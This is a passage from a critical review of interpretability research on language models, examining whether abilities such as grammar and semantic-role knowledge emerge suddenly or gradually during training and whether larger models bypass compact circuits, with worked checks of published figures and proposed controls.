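Researchers also can't tell how fast a change was if it happened between two checkpoints. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), for example, probes for semantic roles reached stable scores within the first 10 to 20 epochs in four models with 0.4 to 57 million parameters. But the scores were measured only every fifth epoch, so the whole rise spans two to four measurements after the start, which is too few to distinguish a jump from steady growth.

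### Grokking and the growth behind a jump

Grokking is the clearest case of steady growth behind a sudden result. Alethea Power and co-authors described this delayed jump from memorising to generalising in 2022. In modular addition, for example, a small network must give the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number. It may fit its training examples long before it gets new ones right.

A year later, Neel Nanda and co-authors worked out how a small transformer did this. It represented each number as a position on several circles and added two numbers by adding their angles, using the identity

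cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Because this method relies on a few frequencies, the researchers could measure it separately from memorisation. They tracked the loss after removing those frequencies from the model's output, or after removing all the others. The circuit for addition grew gradually while performance on new problems was still poor. That performance jumped late, as the training penalty on large weights removed what remained of the memorised solution.

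The singular bias in the agreement example roughly shows why this produces a jump. On a new problem, the general circuit supports the right answer, but the memorised solution interferes. Accuracy stays low until the circuit's support exceeds the interference, even if that support grows steadily.

Grokking can therefore look sudden in a model's behaviour even though the underlying structure develops gradually. The addition circuit grew smoothly while accuracy jumped, which weakens the contrast Aljaafari and colleagues drew between grokking and the smooth structural curves of role circuits.

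### A search for grokking in grammar

Language-model training has no obvious counterpart to the split between training and test problems, because the model learns from ordinary text and sees most of it only once. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) built one from the grammar benchmark BLiMP. Each BLiMP item pairs an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model gets the item right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

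For each item, the researchers took the shortest phrase that contained the error and the words needed to recognise it, here "this sketches", along with the correct version, "this sketch". If either phrase occurred in the training text, the item counted as exposed. Otherwise it counted as unexposed, even if the model had seen the same rule applied to other words.

Models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters were each trained for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text, with a checkpoint saved every 100 steps. The 60-million-parameter model was trained three times with different seeds. The delay was the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on exposed items and reaching 80% on unexposed ones. It was 500 to 600 steps for irregular participles ("the mushroom went bad", not "gone bad") and 300 to 900 for two kinds of subject–verb agreement.

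Muckatira and colleagues redrew the groups at random 1,000 times to check that the delay didn't just come from comparing groups of different sizes. Random groups rarely produced delays as long as the real ones. The paper reports delayed generalisation in five grammatical phenomena, but six had passed the earlier selection stages. The sixth, a second test of agreement between determiners and nouns, showed no delay in any run, and the researchers then left it out of the main analysis. Finding the delay in five of six phenomena is still a good result, though less uniform than the paper's headline suggests.

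#### Memorised phrases or common words

The delay could reflect word frequency rather than models memorising phrases before learning the rules. Phrases that occur in 200 million tokens tend to contain common words, and models learn common words sooner. Random regrouping controls for group size but not for word frequency. Matching exposed and unexposed items by word frequency would be a stronger control.

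An item also counted as "exposed" if its phrase appeared anywhere in the training window. If the phrase first appeared at step 1,900, the item was counted as exposed from the beginning, even if the model had passed 80% a thousand steps earlier. So some of the early success on exposed items could have come before the model saw their phrases.

The curves don't look much like grokking either. Muckatira and colleagues published the average margin alongside accuracy, and for the test with "this sketch" the figures were:

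| Step | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −2.34 | 17% |
| 300 | −1.61 | 28% |
| 400 | −0.82 | 44% |
| 500 | 0.23 | 70% |
| 600 | 0.57 | 72% |
| 2,000 | 3.12 | 90% |

Between steps 200 and 500, accuracy made 73% of its total gain but the margin made only 47%, so accuracy overstates how much of the learning happened in those 300 steps. The margin also rose faster then than later, so the early improvement was real, but it was not a jump after a long plateau.

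The researchers found supporting changes inside the models. In one attention head, for example, the share of attention going from the noun to the determiner rose by about 0.8 between step 100 and the end of the delay. This is consistent with the model learning the relevant dependency, but comparing two checkpoints can't show how quickly the head changed.

The number of bits the model needed to encode the grammatical phrases fell mostly during the delay, which Muckatira and colleagues interpret as evidence that the model was learning the grammatical pattern. But 75% of the recorded fall in general training loss also occurred between steps 100 and 600, so shorter codes at that stage could simply mean that the model was getting better at predicting words.

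The 35-million-parameter model reached 80% on most unexposed sets sooner than the 130-million-parameter one. The researchers suggest that limited capacity forces small models to find general patterns earlier. But they trained the larger model at half the learning rate, which could also explain the difference.

### Single words and combinations of words

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found both shapes within one training run. The study followed OLMo-2 1B at 37 checkpoints over its first 36,000 steps. At each checkpoint, probes had to separate pairs of sentences of four kinds:

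- "She betrayed the woman" against "She greeted the woman", where one word carries the moral meaning;
- reviews with "excellent" against "terrible", a difference in sentiment;
- "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" against the same sentence with "humiliate", where the moral judgement depends on a combination of words;
- "She handed the finished report" against "She handed finished the report", a difference in syntax.

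The study dates the onset of each ability to the first checkpoint where probe accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 70%.

| Property | Accuracy from word counts alone | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment words | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral combinations | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

Reblitz-Richardson describes the curves for single words as step-like and the other two as gradual, and suggests that a model can pick up local word statistics quickly but takes longer to learn how to combine words. This explanation is plausible and resembles the idea that models learn what a preposition predicts before they learn how the verb changes that prediction.

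The contrast looks weaker in the published numbers. According to the text, the whole rise for single words happened within one interval of 1,000 steps. But in the table for moral words, accuracy is 59% at step 0, 73% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000, so less than half of the rise came in the first interval. For this model, 1,000 steps also cover about 2.1 billion tokens, ten times as much text as Muckatira and colleagues used for an entire run, so a process that looks drawn out in their study could fit between two of these checkpoints.

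A fixed threshold of 70% also makes any ability with a low ceiling appear to start later. Suppose two probes start at 50% and approach their ceilings at the same relative speed, following 1 − e^(−t/τ). The probe with a 96% ceiling reaches 70% after 0.57τ, while the one with a 77% ceiling takes 1.35τ, more than twice as long. This could explain part of the gap between steps 1,000 and 5,000, though probably not all of it.

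The order of the two later abilities is uncertain too. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the probe for moral combinations with four different divisions of the sentences into training and test sets. The onsets were at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000, two before the onset for syntax at step 6,000 and two after it. All four repetitions used the same trained model, so they don't show how much the timing would vary between training runs.

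#### A better test of combinations

Reblitz-Richardson recognises that the order of onsets exactly follows the word-count baselines, so relies on a different test for the main claim. The sentences about moral combinations came in four constructions. A probe trained on three of them had to classify sentences of the fourth, which shared almost none of the contrasting words. At the end of full training, the probe scored 85%, compared with 60% for a classifier that used word counts. This is good evidence that the model represented something more general than individual words.

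On this measure, accuracy rose from 55% at step 0 to 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% from step 9,000. The combinations had made 43% of their gain by step 2,000, while moral words had made 41% of theirs by step 1,000. The combinations took about twice as long, which suggests a difference in speed more than two distinct kinds of learning.

#### Apparent change after a probe levels off

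The study also shows how a measure can create the appearance of gradual change. After the accuracy of the probe for moral words had levelled off, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the model's activations and recorded how much was needed to push accuracy below 60%. The average amount fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which made the representation seem to be slowly growing more fragile.

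But the same amount of noise does more damage to small activations than to large ones, and the size of the activations differs between layers and changes during training. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations in every layer to a standard size, the average barely changed, from 13.8 to 15.0. Most of the continued change in the raw figures therefore reflected the scale of the activations, which a study reporting only those figures would have missed.

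### Verbs and their arguments

A verb largely determines which roles can accompany it. The next word is likely to name a recipient after "gave the burritos to the" but a destination after "walked to the". *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) used such sentences to study when GPT-2 small learned this difference. Unlike the COMPASS prompts, these sentences pair different verbs with the same preposition, so differences in the model's predictions couldn't come from "to the" alone.

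Jian and Manning averaged the model's next-word predictions for each verb over many natural sentences, then measured how far apart two verbs' predictions were. For distributions A and B with average M, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

D(A, B) = ½ Σ A × ln(A/M) + ½ Σ B × ln(B/M),

where the sums run over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the model predicts exactly the same words after both verbs. The researchers had 450 checkpoints, which let them see when the predictions first separated.

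By step 300, GPT-2 had clearly separated giving verbs and motion verbs into two groups. Differences between the groups appeared about 50 steps before differences among verbs of the same group. For verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", which both take "with", the two kinds of difference appeared together. Jian and Manning conclude that the model learns about classes of verbs before individual verbs. To test the alternative, they counted which words accompanied each verb in growing samples of text. In those counts, unlike in GPT-2, individual verbs diverged before the classes emerged.

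The 50-step lead is weaker evidence, because the researchers detected class differences with a statistical test and individual differences from a rise in the average divergence. A test on about 70 verbs may detect a small, consistent difference before the average visibly rises.

The model also learned different constructions in the same order in all three runs. Before step 100, it began to distinguish verbs that need an object from those that don't. It began to distinguish verb classes after step 100 and relative clauses after step 1,000. Within relative clauses, the median onset was step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give". Jian and Manning call these discrete stages.

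#### Why an earlier study found parallel learning

In 2023, Linnea Evanson and co-authors reported a similar order but described the learning as gradual and parallel. Jian and Manning attribute the difference to study design. The earlier study inferred the model's knowledge of sentence structure from its accuracy on subject–verb agreement, while theirs directly measured the model's predictions about arguments. Accuracy starts at chance and can fall before it rises, so it is hard to tell when learning begins. Divergence starts near zero, so its first clear increase marks the start of learning.

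Both descriptions may be right, because they concern different parts of the curve. If a model starts learning one construction at step 100 and another at step 1,000, and keeps improving on both until step 100,000, it starts learning them in sequence but learns them in parallel for 99% of the time. Jian and Manning's own results show rapid early learning about classes, followed by long refinement of individual verbs. The divergence between classes peaked at step 1,000 or 3,000, but verbs of the same class kept separating until the end of training.

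Jian and Manning regard divergence as safe from artificial steepness because it is continuous, but it does not grow in proportion to the difference in probability. Suppose the only possible next words are "family" and "airport". If one verb gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other gives 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.02. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 against 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.37. The difference in probability has grown fourfold, from 0.2 to 0.8, but the divergence has grown 18-fold. When the difference is small, the divergence is roughly proportional to its square, so if the difference grows steadily from zero, the divergence looks flat at first and then speeds up. Plotting the square root of the divergence would largely remove this effect. It would not change the order of the onsets much, but it could make each one look less abrupt.

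### TRACE and its phase transitions

The COMPASS paper cites earlier work by the same researchers among reports of sharp, grokking-like shifts. Their first TRACE paper dated such shifts to the point where the curves for loss curvature and intrinsic dimension crossed.

Aljaafari and colleagues calculate the curvature score by dividing the total curvature by the square root of the number of directions that effectively share it. If three directions have curvatures of 8, 1 and 1, the total is 10, the effective number is about 1.9 and the score is 7.3. If the same total is split equally among the three, the score falls to 5.8. A high score therefore means that the loss is steep in a few directions.

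The estimate of intrinsic dimension uses each vector's distances to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. It equals one divided by the average of ln(r₂/r₁). Neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension, because points in a high-dimensional space have many neighbours about equally far away.

Neither number measures meaning, so the case for a semantic transition depends on what else happened at the same time. To test whether the pattern depended on particular components, the researchers removed the MLPs or left only one attention head per layer. The crossing remained in every version. They take this as a sign that abstraction emerges robustly, but it could equally mean that the pattern accompanies almost any successful training, whether or not a model learns semantic roles. Training the same models on shuffled sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

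They had also expected the information shared between the input and the internal vectors to decrease at the transition. Their estimates were too unstable to confirm this, and they moved the results to an appendix.

The TRACE models' early success at producing words of the right category depends on a lenient test. A model could score 100% by producing a noun wherever one belongs, even if it almost never produced the right noun. COMPASS requires the exact word, so the same ability would tend to appear later in training.

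Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) present the method as a toolkit in a second paper, *TRACE*. They trained a two-layer model on 50,000 artificial sentences for 70,000 steps. Probe confidence for central roles, such as the agent, stabilised early, while confidence for Location and Destination kept fluctuating. The researchers interpret this as delayed learning of the less central roles, and treat dips in confidence as signs of a phase transition.

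The toolkit's use of probes allows a simpler explanation. Its example code loads ready-made probes and applies them during training. If the model's internal space rotates, a fixed probe will lose confidence even though the information is still there. Reblitz-Richardson instead trained new probes at every checkpoint, which avoids this problem but hides changes in how the model stores the information. Using both kinds of probe would show whether the model had lost the information or was storing it differently.

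### Checks for either claim

A claim that a mechanism formed suddenly can be wrong in different ways from a claim that it developed gradually, so the two claims need partly different checks.

| Claim | Check | Error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Plot the log-probability margin next to accuracy | A threshold that turns steady growth into a jump |
| Sudden | Save several checkpoints within the rise | A slow change hidden between two measurements |
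| Sudden | Compare with word counts and match items by word frequency | Early learning of common words that looks like a new ability |
| Gradual | Plot single items and single runs before averaging | Many jumps that add up to a smooth curve |
| Gradual | Repeat the measurement at one checkpoint with new prompts | Noise in the method that looks like continuing change |
| Gradual | Correct for changes in the scale of activations | A trend in the units rather than in the representation |

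Researchers should also report how long the rise took, both as a share of training and as the ratio of its end step to its start step. A rise from step 500 to step 2,000 takes up about 1% of a Pythia run but is a fourfold increase in the number of steps, so readers may call it sudden or gradual depending on which figure they see.

Before applying an analysis to a model, researchers can test it on simulated data. They could generate one set of curves that rise over 100 steps and another set that rise over 50,000, add realistic noise, and sample both at the checkpoints they plan to use. If the analysis classifies both sets the same way, it can't show whether the real model learned suddenly or gradually.

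## Whether larger models bypass compact circuits

A method of analysis that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Aljaafari and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the first COMPASS paper, from November 2025, that larger models sometimes bypass localised circuits. If they are right, a circuit found in a small model could be a poor guide to how a large one handles meaning. But the paper contains very little evidence for the claim, and "bypass" could mean several things.

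### Where the claim comes from

The claim doesn't reappear in the body of the paper. Its closest support is a contrast between two Pythia models. Removing the Beneficiary circuit from the 1-billion-parameter model never did enough damage to meet the threshold for indispensability, whereas an appendix reports that all roles became necessary in the 14-million-parameter model. So "larger" here means one billion parameters, which is small for a modern language model.

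Even this contrast is doubtful. The appendix gives dates for Instrument, Location, Goal and Time but not for Beneficiary, and other details in the same passage seem to describe the 410-million-parameter model. The result also depends on which definition of indispensability the researchers applied. Under the rule in the paper's algorithm, a circuit can fail the test because it does the whole task by itself, which is nearly the opposite of the model bypassing it.

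COMPASS's fixed budget of 200 edges could also create the contrast. Pythia-14M, with six layers of four attention heads each, has 436 edges if we count them as Makou and colleagues do for other Pythia models. The budget is therefore 46% of its edges, compared with 2% in Pythia-1B. (The figures are 18% and 0.7% if each head's three inputs count separately.) Removing that much of a small model would damage almost any ability, so every role's circuit could look indispensable in Pythia-14M whether or not the role's mechanism was compact.

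According to the abstract of the January 2026 revision, larger models reuse similar components and rewire the connections. This differs from the earlier claim because it implies that larger models do have compact circuits.

### Four meanings of "bypass"

A larger model could appear to bypass a compact circuit for four reasons, and each needs a different test.

| What may be happening | Test | Result that would support it |
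|---|---|---|
| Spread: many components share the computation | In each model, find the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed level of faithfulness | The circuit takes up a growing share of the model |
| Backup: a compact circuit does the task, but other components can replace it | Run the circuit alone, then remove it from the model | It works alone, but removing it does little damage |
| Rewiring: the circuit is compact but has different connections | Match components by what they do, then compare their connections | Connections differ more between models than between repeated extractions from one model |
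| Method failure: a compact circuit exists, but the method misses it | Apply a second method at the same circuit size | The second method finds a compact circuit that works |

COMPASS can't test whether computation is spread beyond a compact circuit, because it returns 200 edges even if the model uses more. The revision reports that 95% of each main circuit's attribution mass lies in 15–18 nodes in Pythia-14M, 23–28 in Pythia-410M, 23–25 in Pythia-1B and 20–25 in Llama 3.2 1B. But these counts cover only the selected edges, so they don't show how much the rest of the model contributes.

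### Reused components and rewired connections

Aljaafari and colleagues compared models by calculating the Jaccard overlap of the 30 heaviest nodes and of the 30 heaviest edges in each role circuit. In the revision, node overlap was 0.24 between Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, 0.29 between 14M and 1B, 0.42 between 410M and 1B, and highest, at 0.51, between Pythia-1B and Llama. Edge overlap was only 0.11–0.17.

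Measuring node overlap between two models requires deciding which of their components correspond. The paper defines node overlap as Jaccard overlap but gives no rule for matching components, so the comparison presumably relies on labels such as "layer 12, head 2". But Pythia-410M has 24 layers of 16 heads, Pythia-1B has 16 layers of 8, and Llama has 16 layers of 32. If numbering starts at 0, layer 12 is halfway through Pythia-410M but three-quarters of the way through the other two. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so two heads with the same number in different models need not have anything in common.

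MLPs alone could account for most of the overlap. Pythia-1B's input, output and 16 MLPs all have namesakes in Pythia-410M. If both lists of 30 nodes included these 18 and shared no attention heads, the overlap would be

18 / (30 + 30 − 18) = 0.43,

which is almost exactly the reported 0.42. The same 18 labels exist in Llama, where an overlap of 0.51 corresponds to about 20 shared nodes. The higher figure may therefore mean only that Llama and Pythia-1B have the same number of layers.

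The comparisons with Pythia-14M are even harder to interpret. That model has only 32 nodes, so a list of its top 30 would include almost all of them. The overlap would then mostly measure how many of the larger model's top nodes have labels that also exist in Pythia-14M.

#### Is the wiring really different?

Low edge overlap is weak evidence of rewiring, because an edge can match only if the nodes at both ends match. Suppose two lists share 18 of 30 nodes, and the edges are spread evenly over the nodes. Then both ends match for about 36% of edges, or 11 of 30. An edge overlap of 0.14, the middle of the reported range, means about seven edges matched, so by this rough estimate the two models share most of the edges they could share.

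Makou and colleagues found that repeated extractions from a single model also give different edges. To show rewiring, researchers would need to compare the difference between models with this variation. The published COMPASS comparisons don't include such a baseline.

Aljaafari and colleagues also compared the overall shape of the circuits, which doesn't require matching individual nodes. They represented each circuit's 50 strongest edges as a matrix called a Laplacian. Its diagonal holds the total weight of the edges at each node, and its other entries are the edge weights with a minus sign. The eigenvalues of this matrix reflect how the circuit is connected. The spectral distance between circuits i and j is

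d = √[(1/k) × Σ (λ_m(i) − λ_m(j))²],

where λ_m is the mth smallest eigenvalue and the sum runs over the k smallest. The paper gives k as 16 in one place and 20 in another. Distances were about 0.05–0.15 for pairs that included Pythia-14M, but only 0.006–0.018 between the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models. The researchers interpret small distances as evidence that information flows through the circuits in similar ways.

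However, the distance also depends on the size of the scores. A chain of three nodes, A–B–C, has eigenvalues 0, 0.3 and 0.9 if each edge has weight 0.3, and 0, 0.03 and 0.09 if each edge has weight 0.03. The two chains are therefore 0.49 apart despite having the same shape. A triangle with weights of 0.03 has eigenvalues 0, 0.09 and 0.09, so it is only 0.03 from the second chain.

Larger models spread attribution across many more edges, so each edge's share of the total tends to be smaller. Two large models could have a tiny spectral distance just because all their eigenvalues are close to zero. Rescaling each circuit's weights to the same total before comparing shapes would remove this effect.

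A better way to match components is by function. Tigges and colleagues did this for the John-and-Mary task and found name-mover, copy-suppression and S-inhibition heads in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All but the smallest of these models also used duplicate-token heads, which detect that a name has already appeared. These results support the idea that larger models reuse the same types of component, though not necessarily for semantic roles.

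### Role neurons in small and larger models

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, by Carla Griffiths and Mirco Musolesi, provides the most direct evidence that semantic roles become less localised. They trained four models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters in the transformer layers, on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each model then answered questions about roles by marking a span of text. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the answer to "Who took a walk?" is "the dog", the Agent. F1 measures how well the marked words match the right answer.

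Griffiths and Musolesi first asked how much the models had learned about roles before any training on these questions. They froze the transformer layers and trained only the word vectors and a simple output layer. For comparison, they did the same with untrained transformer layers and also fine-tuned the whole model.

| Transformer parameters | F1, untrained layers | F1, frozen layers | F1, whole model fine-tuned |
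|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2% | 36.4% | 44.6% |
| 3.2 million | 25.3% | 39.6% | 53.3% |
| 18.9 million | 25.5% | 43.6% | 63.8% |
| 56.7 million | 26.1% | 44.7% | 65.8% |

Ordinary language training therefore added 12 to 19 points over the untrained layers. But this information seems to have become usable in large part because of the new word vectors. When the researchers also froze the word vectors, except the one for the marker between question and sentence, the pre-trained layers had no significant advantage in the two smaller models and advantages of 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger ones. The layers probably encode some information about roles before fine-tuning, but less than the main comparison suggests.

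#### Agent neurons and Time neurons

Griffiths and Musolesi tested whether particular neurons mattered. They identified neurons that responded selectively to a role, set those neurons' weights to zero, fine-tuned the model, and measured F1 on questions about that role.

| Transformer parameters | Change in Agent F1 without Agent neurons | Change in Time F1 without Time neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | −2.9 points | −2.4 points |
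| 3.2 million | −1.9 points | −4.9 points |
| 18.9 million | +1.9 points | −2.4 points |
| 56.7 million | +14.4 points | −4.9 points |

They conclude that small models depend on their Agent neurons, while in larger models these neurons are redundant or interfere. Time neurons appear to matter at every model size. Removing the neurons for Location or Manner never reduced F1 on those roles. They take this as a sign that these roles either have no specialised neurons or are spread over many.

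The changes involve too few questions to support most of these claims. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 500 questions, including 104 about agents and 41 about times, with each answer marked right or wrong. If so, the loss for Time was one question in two of the models and two questions in the others. For Agent, the changes were −3, −2, +2 and +15 questions. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, and the models' overall F1 on this test was only 2–8% before any ablation. The gain of 15 questions is large enough to be interesting, but it may reflect an unusually poor run of the intact model.

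The experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia provide more convincing evidence, since they used five seeds and compared each result with the effect of removing random neurons. The neurons were removed after the output layer was trained, with no retraining afterward. Removing Agent neurons reduced Agent F1 by 9.4 points in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) but by only 0.8 in GPT-2 Medium (355 million). The loss was 8.3 points in Pythia-70M and 1.5 in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, F1 rose by 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Removing random neurons had almost no effect.

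The finding that Agent neurons matter less in larger models replicates, but the finding that they interfere does not. The results for Time are mixed. In GPT-2, the larger model lost more (3.9 points compared with 0.5), the reverse of the pattern for Agent. A general shift away from specialised neurons should have affected both roles.

The method could also explain why the effect for Agent shrinks in larger models. In the custom models, the researchers selected at most 20 neurons per layer, which is 4% of a layer in the smallest model but only 0.7% in the largest. If the larger model uses 60 Agent neurons, removing 20 may do little damage even though the 60 form a compact group. Measuring how many neurons must be removed to halve Agent F1 would distinguish these possibilities.

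#### More components, but a smaller share

Griffiths and Musolesi also removed whole attention layers and whole MLPs, one at a time, and ranked them by how much removing each one lowered Agent F1. They then counted how many of the top-ranked components accounted for 80% of the total drop.

| Model | Components needed | Components in the model | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 2.3 | 4 | 58% |
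| 3.2 million | 4.7 | 8 | 58% |
| 18.9 million | 6.3 | 12 | 53% |
| 56.7 million | 7.3 | 16 | 46% |
| GPT-2 Small | 11.3 | 24 | 47% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21.3 | 48 | 44% |

They describe this as a transition from concentrated to distributed organisation, but the share of components needed falls from 58% to 44% as the models get larger. An even spread of importance would require 80% at every size, so importance is less evenly spread in the larger models. The number of components needed rises mainly because larger models have more components. The results can therefore support either side, depending on whether "compact" refers to the number of components or their proportion.

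### Do circuits grow with the model?

Tigges and colleagues found a similar increase in absolute numbers, though their circuits, unlike those in COMPASS, could grow when a task required it. The average number of nodes rose with model size on all four tasks, with correlations of 0.6 for choosing a pronoun, 0.72 for both the John-and-Mary task and subject–verb agreement, and 0.9 for choosing a later year. Pythia has only six sizes between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, so a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the one for choosing a later year clearly does.

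The larger models' circuits also kept more of their nodes from one checkpoint to another. This would be surprising if those models had stopped relying on particular components.

Makou and colleagues provide the clearest figures on edges. The table shows the circuits they used to choose their settings for the copying task.

| Model | Edges in the model | Share in the circuit | Approximate edges in the circuit |
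|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 32.9% | 440 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,400 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,500 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.4% | 940 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,100 |

Parameter count is a poor measure of how many connections, or edges, a model has. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M but only an eighth as many edges, because it has fewer layers and heads. Any comparison of just these two models, including the one in COMPASS, therefore confounds size with architecture.

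Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B are a fairer comparison, since both have 24 layers of 16 heads. The larger model's circuit was smaller, but it reproduced the full model's output less closely. When Makou and colleagues removed the selected circuit, copying accuracy fell to zero in all five models. Pythia-1.4B therefore could not copy without its circuit, which contained 2.6% of its edges. This is strong evidence against a bypass on this task, in a model larger than any in the COMPASS study.

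How compact a circuit looks also depends on the units used to describe it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size but roughly as necessary for the tasks. A mechanism that seems spread over many neurons may therefore involve relatively few features.

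How compact a circuit is also depends on the task. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports compact circuits for algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic, and more distributed ones for natural language. If this holds generally, semantic-role circuits may be less compact than results on copying suggest. Researchers who test small models on simple tasks and large models on complex ones might also mistake an effect of the task for an effect of size.

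### What takes over after an ablation

A compact circuit can seem unnecessary if the model performs well without it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that this happens when language models recall facts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later layer's output changed, partly compensating for the loss. They also found late MLPs that lowered the score of the model's most likely answer. The compensation occurred even though the models were trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained it.

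*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this work to single attention heads and to text from across the training distribution. Self-repair occurred in several models, but it was noisy and incomplete, and its strength varied between heads. Because of self-repair, ablating a component can make it look less important than it is.

This could explain a result like the one for Beneficiary, where the circuit seems to help but removing it does too little damage to pass the test. It could also explain why larger models were less affected when Trott and a co-author ablated heads that distinguish word senses. But such results don't necessarily mean the model has a spare mechanism.

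#### Backups and counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a core component adds 4 units to the margin in favour of the right answer, and a later component always subtracts a quarter of whatever the core adds. The intact model then has a margin of 3. Removing the core takes away its 4 units, but the later component no longer subtracts 1, so the margin falls by only 3. It looks as though the model has repaired a quarter of the damage, although no component has taken over the core's job.

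Ahmad and colleagues call the later component a counterweight. They tested the idea on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had to judge whether simple factual statements were true or false. For each true statement there was a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, and the researchers could set the core's activation anywhere between its values on the two. If counterweights work in this way, a later component's contribution should follow a straight line:

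E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here λ is 1 when the core has its normal activation, −1 when it has the activation for the opposite verdict, and 0 halfway between the two. "Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core. The slope γ is negative for a counterweight and positive for a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict contributions at two settings in between. The predictions explained 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. A component that switched on only after serious damage would not have followed a straight line.

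Ahmad and colleagues chose these components because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere. But they found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the John-and-Mary task, where seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Compensation therefore occurs in a model with 124 million parameters as well as in models with 9 billion, so there is little reason to think that it appears only in larger models.

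Removing a component from an intact model could also help distinguish a real backup from a counterweight. Performance should improve if the component is a counterweight, because counterweights oppose the right answer, but removing an idle backup should change nothing until the main circuit is also gone. If the improvement after Griffiths and Musolesi removed Agent neurons from their largest model was real, it could have come from removing counterweights.

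### Small cores in models with billions of parameters

The same experiment provides evidence for compact mechanisms in models well above one billion parameters. In each of the four models, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. In Llama-3-8B, it was a single neuron in layer 18. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed these neurons because their activity differed most between true and false statements, and a later search based only on the weights found them again.

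The percentage comes from giving the neurons the activation for the opposite verdict. If they alone determined the answer, this would have reversed the margin completely, a change of 200%. The neurons are important, but other components can outweigh them, because 43–47% of the original margin remained and the models still favoured the right verdict on average.

They also carry a true-or-false judgment that the model may need many other components to reach. To judge whether a statement is true, the model must recall the relevant fact, and a single neuron in a middle layer is unlikely to do this alone. The result shows that a large model can route much of its answer through a very small core, but not that the whole mechanism is small.

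*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) studies whole circuits in Qwen3-8B. The study first fixed each circuit at 2.5% of the model's edges, then searched for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85. For two of its tasks, the fixed circuits seemed to contain more edges than the model needed, so a small share of edges can be enough in an 8-billion-parameter model too. But even in Pythia-1.4B, 2.5% would be about 2,000 edges, and Qwen3-8B has far more edges than Pythia-1.4B. COMPASS stops at 200 edges, so it could miss a circuit of that size.

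### When the method fails on larger models

Larger models can also appear to bypass compact circuits because the circuit discovery method works less well on them. On the copying task, EAP-IG circuits recovered far less of the larger Pythia models' accuracy than ACDC circuits of the same size. A researcher who used only EAP-IG might have wrongly concluded that the larger models had no compact circuit for copying. COMPASS uses EAP-IG at every model size, so its results could have the same problem.

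An evaluation can also err in the opposite direction, by making a circuit look compact when it depends on many connections that the researchers didn't count. Many studies choose a set of edges but leave all the outgoing connections of the chosen components active during the test. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen edges. Comparisons across model sizes need to keep only the chosen edges active in every test.

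COMPASS's own figures for semantic roles go against a general bypass. In the final Pythia-1B model, the circuits had a faithfulness of about 0.64 for Instrument and 0.78 for Location on the original prompts, so about 2% of the edges reproduced most of the model's performance on these two roles. If Beneficiary differs, the reason may be the role more than the model's size.

None of the studies of 7-to-9-billion-parameter models examined semantic roles. Pythia goes up to 12 billion parameters, so researchers could test the claim within one family. They would need to expand the circuit in each model until all reached the same faithfulness, check it with a second discovery method, and compare the damage from removing it with the damage from removing the same number of random edges. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B would be a good first comparison because they have the same number of layers and heads.
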